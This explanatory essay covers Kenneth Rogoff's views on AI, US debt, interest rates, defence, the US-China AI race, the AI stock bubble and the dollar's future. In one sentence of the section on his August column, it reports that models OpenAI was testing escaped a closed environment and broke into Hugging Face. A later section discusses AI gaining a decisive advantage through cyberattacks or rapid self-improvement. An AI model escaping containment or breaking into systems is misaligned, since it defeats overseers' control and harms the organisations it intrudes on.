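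A Brookings study that Fortune (2026) describes reaches a similar result on a larger scale. Its three authors found that an ordinary productivity boom would turn the primary deficit into a surplus and cut the total deficit by almost five percentage points of GDP. But they expect AI, unlike an ordinary boom, to raise spending, which the hopeful calculation assumes will not happen. Better health care would lengthen lives, so people would draw Social Security for longer, and unemployment would put more people on income support.

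Treasury secretary Scott Bessent is the most prominent defender of the hopeful view. He told a G20 meeting in 2026 that the only way out of debt was to grow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*. He has said that growth from AI will cut the deficit from 6 per cent of GDP to 3. If it did, the debt problem would largely be over. In an economy growing by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, a 3 per cent deficit would lower a debt of 100 per cent of GDP by about two percentage points a year.

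Semafor's *Can AI bail the US out of its debt hole?* reported in June 2025 that Trump's advisers considered 3 per cent real growth more than enough to shrink the debt over time. But with a real interest rate of 2 per cent, that growth offsets a primary deficit of only 1 per cent of GDP, a third of the present one. In *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) adds that even optimists do not forecast as much growth as the budget needs.

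Rogoff told Patel that many countries had got into trouble even when their growth rates exceeded their interest rates, because fiscal policy "isn't mechanical. It's political." If AI able to do all computer-based work arrived within 20 years, he expected today's populism to "seem like nothing" by comparison. His argument explains why a government might waste a boom but does not show that it would, and a large enough boom would leave much more room for political mistakes.

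### Why AI could raise interest rates

The third row of the table depends on AI raising interest rates as well as growth. Rogoff gave Patel several reasons to expect this. Data centres and power stations cost a great deal, and the firms building them compete with governments for the world's savings. In the past, heavy investment also tended to raise wages, which made further investment less profitable. If machines replace workers, this effect weakens and firms keep investing. Patel also suggested that people who expect to be richer later may save less now.

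Rogoff sees AI as only one of the pressures on long-term interest rates, along with government debt, rearmament, climate change, populism and the fragmentation of world trade. These rates did rise around the world in 2026, but with so many causes at work, the rise does not show how much AI contributed.

In April 2025, Cowen had objected that in some standard economic models the real interest rate follows population growth or productivity growth, so slow growth would bring low rates and the debt would stay manageable. Rogoff answered that a slow-growing economy also yields less tax. When he added that AI would push rates up, Cowen replied that productivity would go up too. If *r* and *g* rise by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and AI does not make the debt harder to manage.

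Rogoff agreed that productivity would rise, but said AI undermines the usual reason for expecting an ageing society to have low interest rates. Normally, when there are fewer workers to operate each machine, machines are less profitable and firms will pay less to borrow. If the machines do not need workers, this effect may disappear. That is a reason rates might stay high in an ageing country, but it does not show that they would rise by more than growth does, which is what would make AI harmful through the equation's first term.

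He also cited a paper he had published in the *American Economic Review* in August 2024 with Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing. They studied long-term real interest rates from 1311 to 2022 and found that rates had declined slowly since the Renaissance and tended to return to that trend after a shock. Population and productivity growth did not convincingly explain the movements over such long periods. Rogoff told Cowen that economists who thought otherwise had looked at too few years.

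The paper supports his view that the near-zero rates of the 2010s were abnormal. In August 2026 he returned to the subject with Davis in the Hoover Institution's *Real Interest Rates And Fiscal Prudence*, saying that he had been right about "secular stagnation", the theory that weak demand would keep rates low more or less indefinitely. But a gentle downward trend gives less support to his further claim that rates are now more likely to rise than fall. And if productivity has had little influence on interest rates for seven centuries, an AI boom might raise growth without raising rates much. This is the outcome in the table's second row, and the best one for the Treasury. Rogoff would have to answer that AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers, in which case the historical record is a weaker guide.

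Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told Paul Krugman in August 2026 that the economy's growth rate used to be reliably well above the interest rate on the debt, but that this was starting to change.

### Interest, defence and rearmament

By June 2025 the United States was spending more on interest than on defence, and Treasury yields were about two percentage points higher than a decade earlier, Caixin Global (2025) reported. In December, Fortune (2025) put interest at 15 per cent of federal spending. Rogoff had told Cowen that interest payments were heading for $1 trillion a year. Defence spending, at about 3 per cent of GDP, is about $930 billion. Rogoff calls interest the second-largest item in the budget, while Strain calls it the third, behind Social Security and Medicare. Interest and Medicare cost similar amounts, so their order depends on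 how they are counted.

Other powers spend less on defence. China's official budget for 2025 was about 1.8 trillion yuan, or $250 billion. Outside estimates are higher and, as Patel had pointed out, the same money buys more soldiers and ships there. European Union members spent about €343 billion in 2024, just under 2 per cent of their GDP. Most also belong to NATO, whose members agreed in 2025 to aim to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on core defence by 2035.

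In his October 2025 column, Rogoff feared that military AI would set off a large arms race and make wars with drones and other automated weapons more common. He thought such conflict was as likely to drain tax revenue as to increase it. In 2026 he added that Iran's use of drones showed how AI might erode America's military advantage and force a sharp rise in defence spending. A country that relies on aircraft carriers may have to pay for protection against drones as well as for the carriers, although cheap drones could in principle make defence cheaper.

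An arms race would affect the debt through both the primary deficit and interest rates. If the United States raised defence spending from 3 to 4 per cent of GDP without new taxes, the primary deficit would grow by one point, or about $310 billion a year, and cancel the gain from an extra point of growth. Governments would also borrow more, which Rogoff told Harvard Magazine is why wars almost always push interest rates up. He thought the true cost of the Iran war could approach $1 trillion.

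Rogoff is more positive about rearmament in Europe. He told Patel that it would help European technology and the euro, and give Europe more influence over the international financial system. This follows from his view that a leading currency needs a strong military behind it. German borrowing for defence would also create more safe euro bonds for central banks to hold. But the gains would be uneven. Germany has low debt and can borrow freely, he told Cowen, while Italy already spends about 15 per cent of GDP on old-age support and has high taxes. With interest rates no longer at zero, he expected that European governments would have to give something up.

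Rogoff suggests that the United States buy ships from South Korea, which would let it get more from its defence budget. He thinks it is a mistake to try to build everything at home. American law has long barred the navy from building its ships abroad without a presidential waiver, so the obstacle is partly political.

### From slow growth to a debt crisis

In August 2026, with the debt above $40 trillion, Rogoff asked why Bessent was trying to influence the bond market if he really believed that growth would solve the problem (*Kenneth Rogoff warns that fiddling with bond maturities won't save the US*). The Treasury was buying back long-term bonds and replacing them with short-term debt. This saves money if interest rates soon fall, as Bessent expects. If they rise, the government has to renew its loans sooner at the higher rate, which brings on the outcome in the third row of the table faster.

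Rogoff also wrote that the premium investors used to pay for long-term Treasuries, a large part of the dollar's exorbitant privilege, had mostly disappeared. He warned that a budget crisis could cause the dollar to quickly lose a share of world finance that it might otherwise lose over decades.

Days later, at the Federal Reserve's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, he blamed an almost religious belief among academics that rates would keep falling, 杨 reports in *哈佛经济学家Rogoff：美国需要一场"危机冲击"才能解决债务问题* ("Harvard economist Rogoff: America needs a 'crisis shock' to solve its debt problem"). The yield at the auction of 30-year Treasuries had reached its highest level since 2001. He said the shocks that might set off a crisis within five years included cyberwar and disruption from AI, the technology that Bessent expects to rescue the budget.

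In October Rogoff said in another interview that AI would not solve the debt problem, which the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported under the headline *前IMF首席警告称：美国债务危机靠AI解决不了！* (2026). He said he had only recently begun to worry about an American debt crisis, and had previously feared mainly that debt would slow growth. This change is smaller than it sounds, because in mid-2025 he was already telling Patel that an inflation crisis within a decade was more likely than not. But the cost of the debt, by his count now the second-largest budget item, had changed, and so had his confidence that Washington could absorb a shock larger than the Iran war.

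Rogoff argued that interest rates would keep rising if the expected wave of AI investment arrived. With debt above 100 per cent of GDP, he said, each extra point on rates could cost the government at least as much as it gained in revenue. This is plausible for the first few years. Once the Treasury has replaced its old debt, a one-point rise in rates costs 1 per cent of GDP a year. With revenue at 17 per cent of GDP, an extra point of growth brings in about 0.17 per cent of GDP in the first year, twice that in the second, and 1 per cent only after about six years. If the faster growth lasted longer than that and politicians did not spend the proceeds, the extra revenue would exceed the extra interest.

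In *Je li dužnička kriza jedini način da Amerika preispita prioritete?*, a column that appeared in Croatian two days after the Chinese report, Rogoff (2026) describes how debt crises usually start. A country builds up an unusually large debt that is bearable only because interest rates are low, and then rates rise. He thinks the United States is roughly at that point. Most American homeowners fixed their mortgages while rates were low, but the government did not lock in cheap long-term loans on the same scale. He expects the government to cut the deficit modestly at some stage to delay a crisis, which often works for a while.

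If growth from AI can't pay for debt and defence, Rogoff sees three ways a crisis could go. The Federal Reserve could allow inflation, which he thinks it would do in an extreme case. The government could turn to financial repression, as Japan did, and make pension funds and insurers hold more of its debt. Or voters could accept higher taxes and lower spending, though he believes they would do so only once a crisis had begun. He also said a crisis might not come for 15 years, which would give AI time to raise growth first.

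## The AI race, the AI boom and the dollar: August to November 2026

In June 2025 Rogoff told Patel that the United States was far ahead in technology. By August 2026 he was writing that China quickly closed the gap in AI whenever America seemed to pull away. He made this argument in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026), a Project Syndicate column he wrote after models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investment site Advisor Perspectives reprinted the column on 5 August, and a New Zealand site ran the full text as *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments ...*.

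### The argument of the August column

American AI firms tell Washington that regulation would let China overtake them. Rogoff replies that China has repeatedly imitated or stolen American advances, so racing does not give the United States a lasting lead. Both countries put speed before safety as their models become more dangerous. He concludes that lasting safety will need some international cooperation, as the Cold War eventually needed nuclear arms control.

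Rogoff worries mostly about human error, but he also expects rogue states and terrorists to try to build biological weapons with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He thinks the most immediate danger may be political, because AI makes convincing fake videos cheap to produce and could help an American government of either party tighten its control.

Rogoff also argues that governments can loosen a rule that proves too strict but may be unable to undo the results of rushing. This argument would hold even if America could keep its lead. The firms' best answer is that losing the lead to an authoritarian rival might also be irreversible.

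They have used the China argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The argument may still be right even though firms gain from it, and that depends largely on how close behind China is.

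### How far behind China is

On 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, as Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Both figures leave out the stronger models that American labs have not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

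These gaps support Rogoff's claim that China follows quickly, but they do not show that it catches up, because it could stay three months behind indefinitely.

How China keeps pace is in dispute. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

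If America slowed down, Chinese labs that depend mainly on copying would have less to copy and would slow down too, but labs that depend mainly on their own research could carry on and take the lead. American officials who blame distillation therefore weaken the firms' case against regulation, probably without meaning to. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects outright the idea that China would keep racing and win if America slowed.

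Washington is also trying to widen the gap by limiting China's computing power. Chinese labs had got round earlier export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

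If Moonshot released a model once a year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag would therefore grow by roughly three months, even if each new Kimi arrived as close to the frontier as before. That would be a real gain for the United States, but its lead would still be months rather than years. The rule is too new to show whether Chinese labs will find another way round it.

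### Whether a lead of months is worth having

Rogoff argues that racing for a lead is pointless because no lead lasts. But even a short lead could matter if the leader used it to do something the follower could not later reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. For example, an AI system might disable an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Transformer reports that the idea became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared, along with the belief that human-level AI was close and would arrive suddenly.

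The size of such an advantage depends on how fast AI improves. If some useful ability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and a seven-month lead makes it 2.2 times as capable. If the ability doubles every month, a three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have reason to care about a lead of a few months.

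In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen compares AI to the atomic bomb. It mattered a great deal who built the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that any advantage would be decisive because Chinese labs would probably build a superintelligence soon after American labs did. The leader would lose its monopoly, as America did with the bomb, unless it used its advantage at once. Doing so would mean attacking a nuclear power, which few people who want to win the race openly propose.

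Defence is a more modest reason for wanting a lead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to protect infrastructure against other AI (quoted in Willison 2026). On Epoch AI's figures, American firms would have about half a year to find and repair software flaws before anyone could download a model equally good at exploiting them. This is the best case for speed, because even a temporary lead can be useful. But it is limited, since the half-year helps only if defenders repair the flaws in time, and Pachocki himself calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

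### Whether it is a race at all

Rogoff describes an arms race that neither country is willing to slow. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay from January 2026, argues that there is no single finish line or single winner, because the two countries are following different paths. Transformer gives evidence for this from China. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. It aims to spread AI through industry, support growth and cope with an ageing population. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one national project, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require.

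The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, though they invest far less than their American rivals. Beijing could also change course if it came to see AGI as decisive. But on present evidence, Rogoff's picture fits the American side better than the Chinese one. Wang prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which would depend as much on electricity, factories and firms that know how to use AI as on having the best model.

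Using AI may matter more for the dollar than inventing it. A country's output and tax revenue rise when its firms use AI, whoever trained the model. China could stay three months behind the United States permanently and still gain more if its factories adopted AI faster.

### What an agreement would have to cover

If Beijing is less committed to a race for AGI than Washington assumes, it would give up less by agreeing to limits, which helps Rogoff's case for cooperation. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on enforcement, because nobody can count copies of a model that fits on a few disks the way American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. An agreement would be easier to check if it covered the large data centres that train new models, since these need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of power, but it would do nothing about open-weight models already in circulation.

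To reduce the terrorism risk that Rogoff describes, China would also have to restrict what its labs release. That would put it at some disadvantage, because its labs have won customers abroad, including American technology firms, by offering free models.

The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in May 2026 showed how little the two governments had achieved on AI, according to a summary in CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson, who describes one race between companies and another between superpowers, saw little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Talk of a race makes agreement harder. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference complained that Washington's stated goal of "global dominance" undercut people in China arguing for safety rules. Bessent, whom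 the Wall Street Journal named as the likely leader of official talks on AI, has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard.

### The AI bubble and Korea

The spending on chips and data centres behind this rivalry has also produced a stock market boom. "There is clearly going to be a bursting of the AI bubble," Rogoff said at the Bank of Korea on 12 November 2026, adding that it would be very painful in Korea (Im, 2026, *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks*). He was 100 per cent sure of a huge collapse but did not know when it would come (배, 2026, *로고프 "AI 열풍 붕괴 100% 확신, 한국도 타격"⋯확장재정에 경고*, "Rogoff '100% certain' AI craze will collapse, hitting Korea too").

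AI firms' demand for semiconductors has sharply raised Korean exports. Rogoff called Korea "almost like a suburb of Silicon Valley" and said this was much better than missing the boom, but he warned about the risk to the budget if the government commits itself to spending the extra revenue. For example, if a government that collects and spends 100 receives an extra 10 from booming profits and share prices and commits itself to spending that too, it will have a deficit of 10 when the boom ends, just as the economy needs support. If it had saved the extra 10, its budget would still balance and it would have reserves to spend.

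He also rejected the promise of an age of abundance, which he associated with Elon Musk. He expects upward pressure on prices to continue because AI cannot make more land in Seoul and will use up minerals, and because people will find new things to want. Older Koreans own much of the housing and wealth, while younger ones face more disruption at work. Rogoff thinks reaching a bargain between the generations will be the hardest budget problem.

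Investors were already nervous. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology firms, fell by 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Investors doubted the financing of AI and the returns on it, and wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

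These falls are still small compared with the bursting of a bubble. The Nasdaq lost 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and an equal fall from its October 2026 record would take it to about 6,000. Rogoff gave no date, so a fall of that size would prove him right whenever it came, and a rising market could never disprove his prediction. A collapse in share prices would not mean that AI had failed, since the internet kept spreading after 2000 even though early investors lost most of their money.

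Debt could make a collapse worse. At the same seminar Jaewoo Lee, a former deputy director of the IMF's research department, pointed to heavy borrowing by the largest cloud companies. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that these companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Shareholders bear the loss when share prices fall, but if borrowers default, the loss passes to banks, insurers and pension funds, which may then lend less to everyone else.

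### Whether foreign shares have done better

In 2025 Rogoff told Patel that he expected American shares to do worse than foreign ones, though he was unsure because of AI. American shares did do worse that year, but most of the difference arose in the first half, largely before the interview came out. Over the whole year, MSCI's index of shares in rich countries outside North America returned about 31 per cent in dollars, against about 18 per cent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In the second half, the American index returned about 11 per cent and the foreign one about 10.

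AI also lifted share prices outside the United States. Korea's main share index rose by about three-quarters in 2025, led by its chipmakers. An investor who moved money from American to Korean shares to avoid depending on AI would have earned a great deal but depended on AI as much as before. That investor would also have little protection from the collapse Rogoff now predicts.

### Deficits, yields and an Asian currency

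Later in November Rogoff told the Chosun Daily, a Korean newspaper, that the greatest threat to the dollar was America's own deficits, not China. 吳 (2026) describes the interview in *哈佛學者警告美債失控 美元霸權面臨多極化挑戰* ("Harvard scholar warns US debt is out of control as dollar hegemony faces a multipolar challenge"). In his 2025 conversation with Edwards, Rogoff had already named rising debt and high long-term interest rates among the main dangers. The economist Robert Hodrick also warns in Freedom Frequency's *De-Dollarization and the Status of the US Dollar*, published on 4 November, that complacency about deficits may weaken the currency's dominance.

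Rogoff compared the present with the early 1970s, when Nixon stimulated the economy and high inflation followed. Federal debt was then about 20 per cent of GDP, so a rise in interest rates cost the government about a fifth as much, relative to GDP, as it would now. Federal interest payments have grown over the past decade from about $240 billion, or 1.3 per cent of GDP, to more than $1 trillion, or 3.2 per cent.

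Rogoff thought the yield on ten-year Treasuries could well pass 6 per cent, a level last seen in 2000, within a year. The yield had recently risen to 5 per cent, from about 4.5 per cent in mid-2025. To reach 6 per cent within a year, it would have to rise nearly three times as fast as it has since mid-2025. The article compares the current yield with "about 1 per cent" five years ago, which exaggerates the rise a little, since the yield was about 1.5 per cent in November 2021, according to Treasury data.

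This forecast is hard to reconcile with the one he made in Seoul, because Treasury yields usually fall when a bubble bursts. For yields to pass 6 per cent, the boom would probably have to last another year, or investors would have to sell Treasuries along with shares, as some did in April 2025. If investors sold both, the dollar would be in much more trouble than the yield alone suggests. At the Bank of Korea, Rogoff had also repeated his warning of a debt crisis, as 정 (2026) reports in *로고프 "부채 늘려 부양, 더 깊은 침체 불러..AI거품 꺼지면 한국은 큰 고통"* ("Rogoff: debt-funded stimulus brings a deeper slump; Korea will suffer if the AI bubble bursts").

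Rogoff proposes halving the deficit from 6 to 3 per cent of GDP. Bessent has the same target but expects to reach it through economic growth. Rogoff suggests considering a federal value-added tax, a tax on consumption. Consumption is about 70 per cent of American GDP, so taxing all of it at about 4.3 per cent would raise the required 3 per cent of GDP, or roughly $930 billion a year. If Congress exempted half of consumption, including food, rent and health care, the rate would have to be nearer 9 per cent. Most European countries charge about 20 per cent, so the obstacle to an American value-added tax is political.

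The article also gives the dollar's share of world reserves as 56 per cent, down from about 70 in the early 2000s. The IMF's figure for mid-2025 is 56.3 per cent. Part of the recent fall reflects exchange rates, because euros and yen are worth more in dollars when the dollar weakens. If a central bank holds 58 per cent of its reserves in dollars and other currencies rise by 8.5 per cent against the dollar, the dollar share drops to 56 per cent even if the bank sells no dollars. The IMF attributed nearly all of the fall in the second quarter of 2025 to this effect. The decline since the early 2000s is too large to explain in the same way, but it has been slow. At that average pace, the share would reach 50 per cent in about 11 years.

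Rogoff went further and said that an Asian currency union could form within 20 to 25 years. He had earlier told Okoshi (2021) that Asia would eventually gather around the yuan if China stopped steadying it against the dollar. A yuan bloc would need no treaty, because each country could manage its own currency against the yuan, but a union with a shared currency would need much more. Europe took almost 30 years to get from its first official plan in 1970 to the euro, even though most of its members were military allies. Japan and Korea are allies of the United States, and China still controls the movement of capital. The looser bloc therefore seems much more likely than a union, and it would be enough to shrink the dollar bloc considerably.

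### Whether AI could create new demand for dollars

AI might also strengthen the dollar, as oil once did. Vikram Khanna, a columnist in Singapore, considers this in *From petrodollar to AI dollar* (2026). After the oil shocks of the 1970s, oil exporters earned far more dollars than they could spend. They put the surplus into American securities and dollar deposits, and Western banks lent some of it to developing countries. These "petrodollars" have become less important since about 2014. AI could start a similar cycle if the world buys, finances and trades it in dollars, though Khanna doubts the new cycle will fully replace the old one.

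American exports of AI services differ from the oil trade in who ends up with the dollars. When a German company buys AI services from an American firm, the American firm receives the dollars, so no foreigner gains any to put into Treasuries. Such sales may raise the dollar's price, as Rogoff argued in 2025, but they do not add to reserves. Korea's chip exports are closer to the oil trade. When an American data centre buys Korean memory chips, a foreign company earns dollars that it or the Korean central bank can save. This source of demand would shrink quickly if the AI bubble burst.

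Foreign investment in American AI firms is a less steady source of demand for dollars than the oil trade was. Investors can withdraw their money faster than they put it in, whereas oil importers had to keep buying even in bad years.

Chinese competition limits the effect further. A company in Brazil that runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers pays no licence fee, although it may still need dollars for the chips. A Chinese model that is three months behind but free may be good enough for most office work. The "AI dollar" therefore depends on an American lead large enough that customers abroad would pay for it, and the gaps measured in late 2026 are small.
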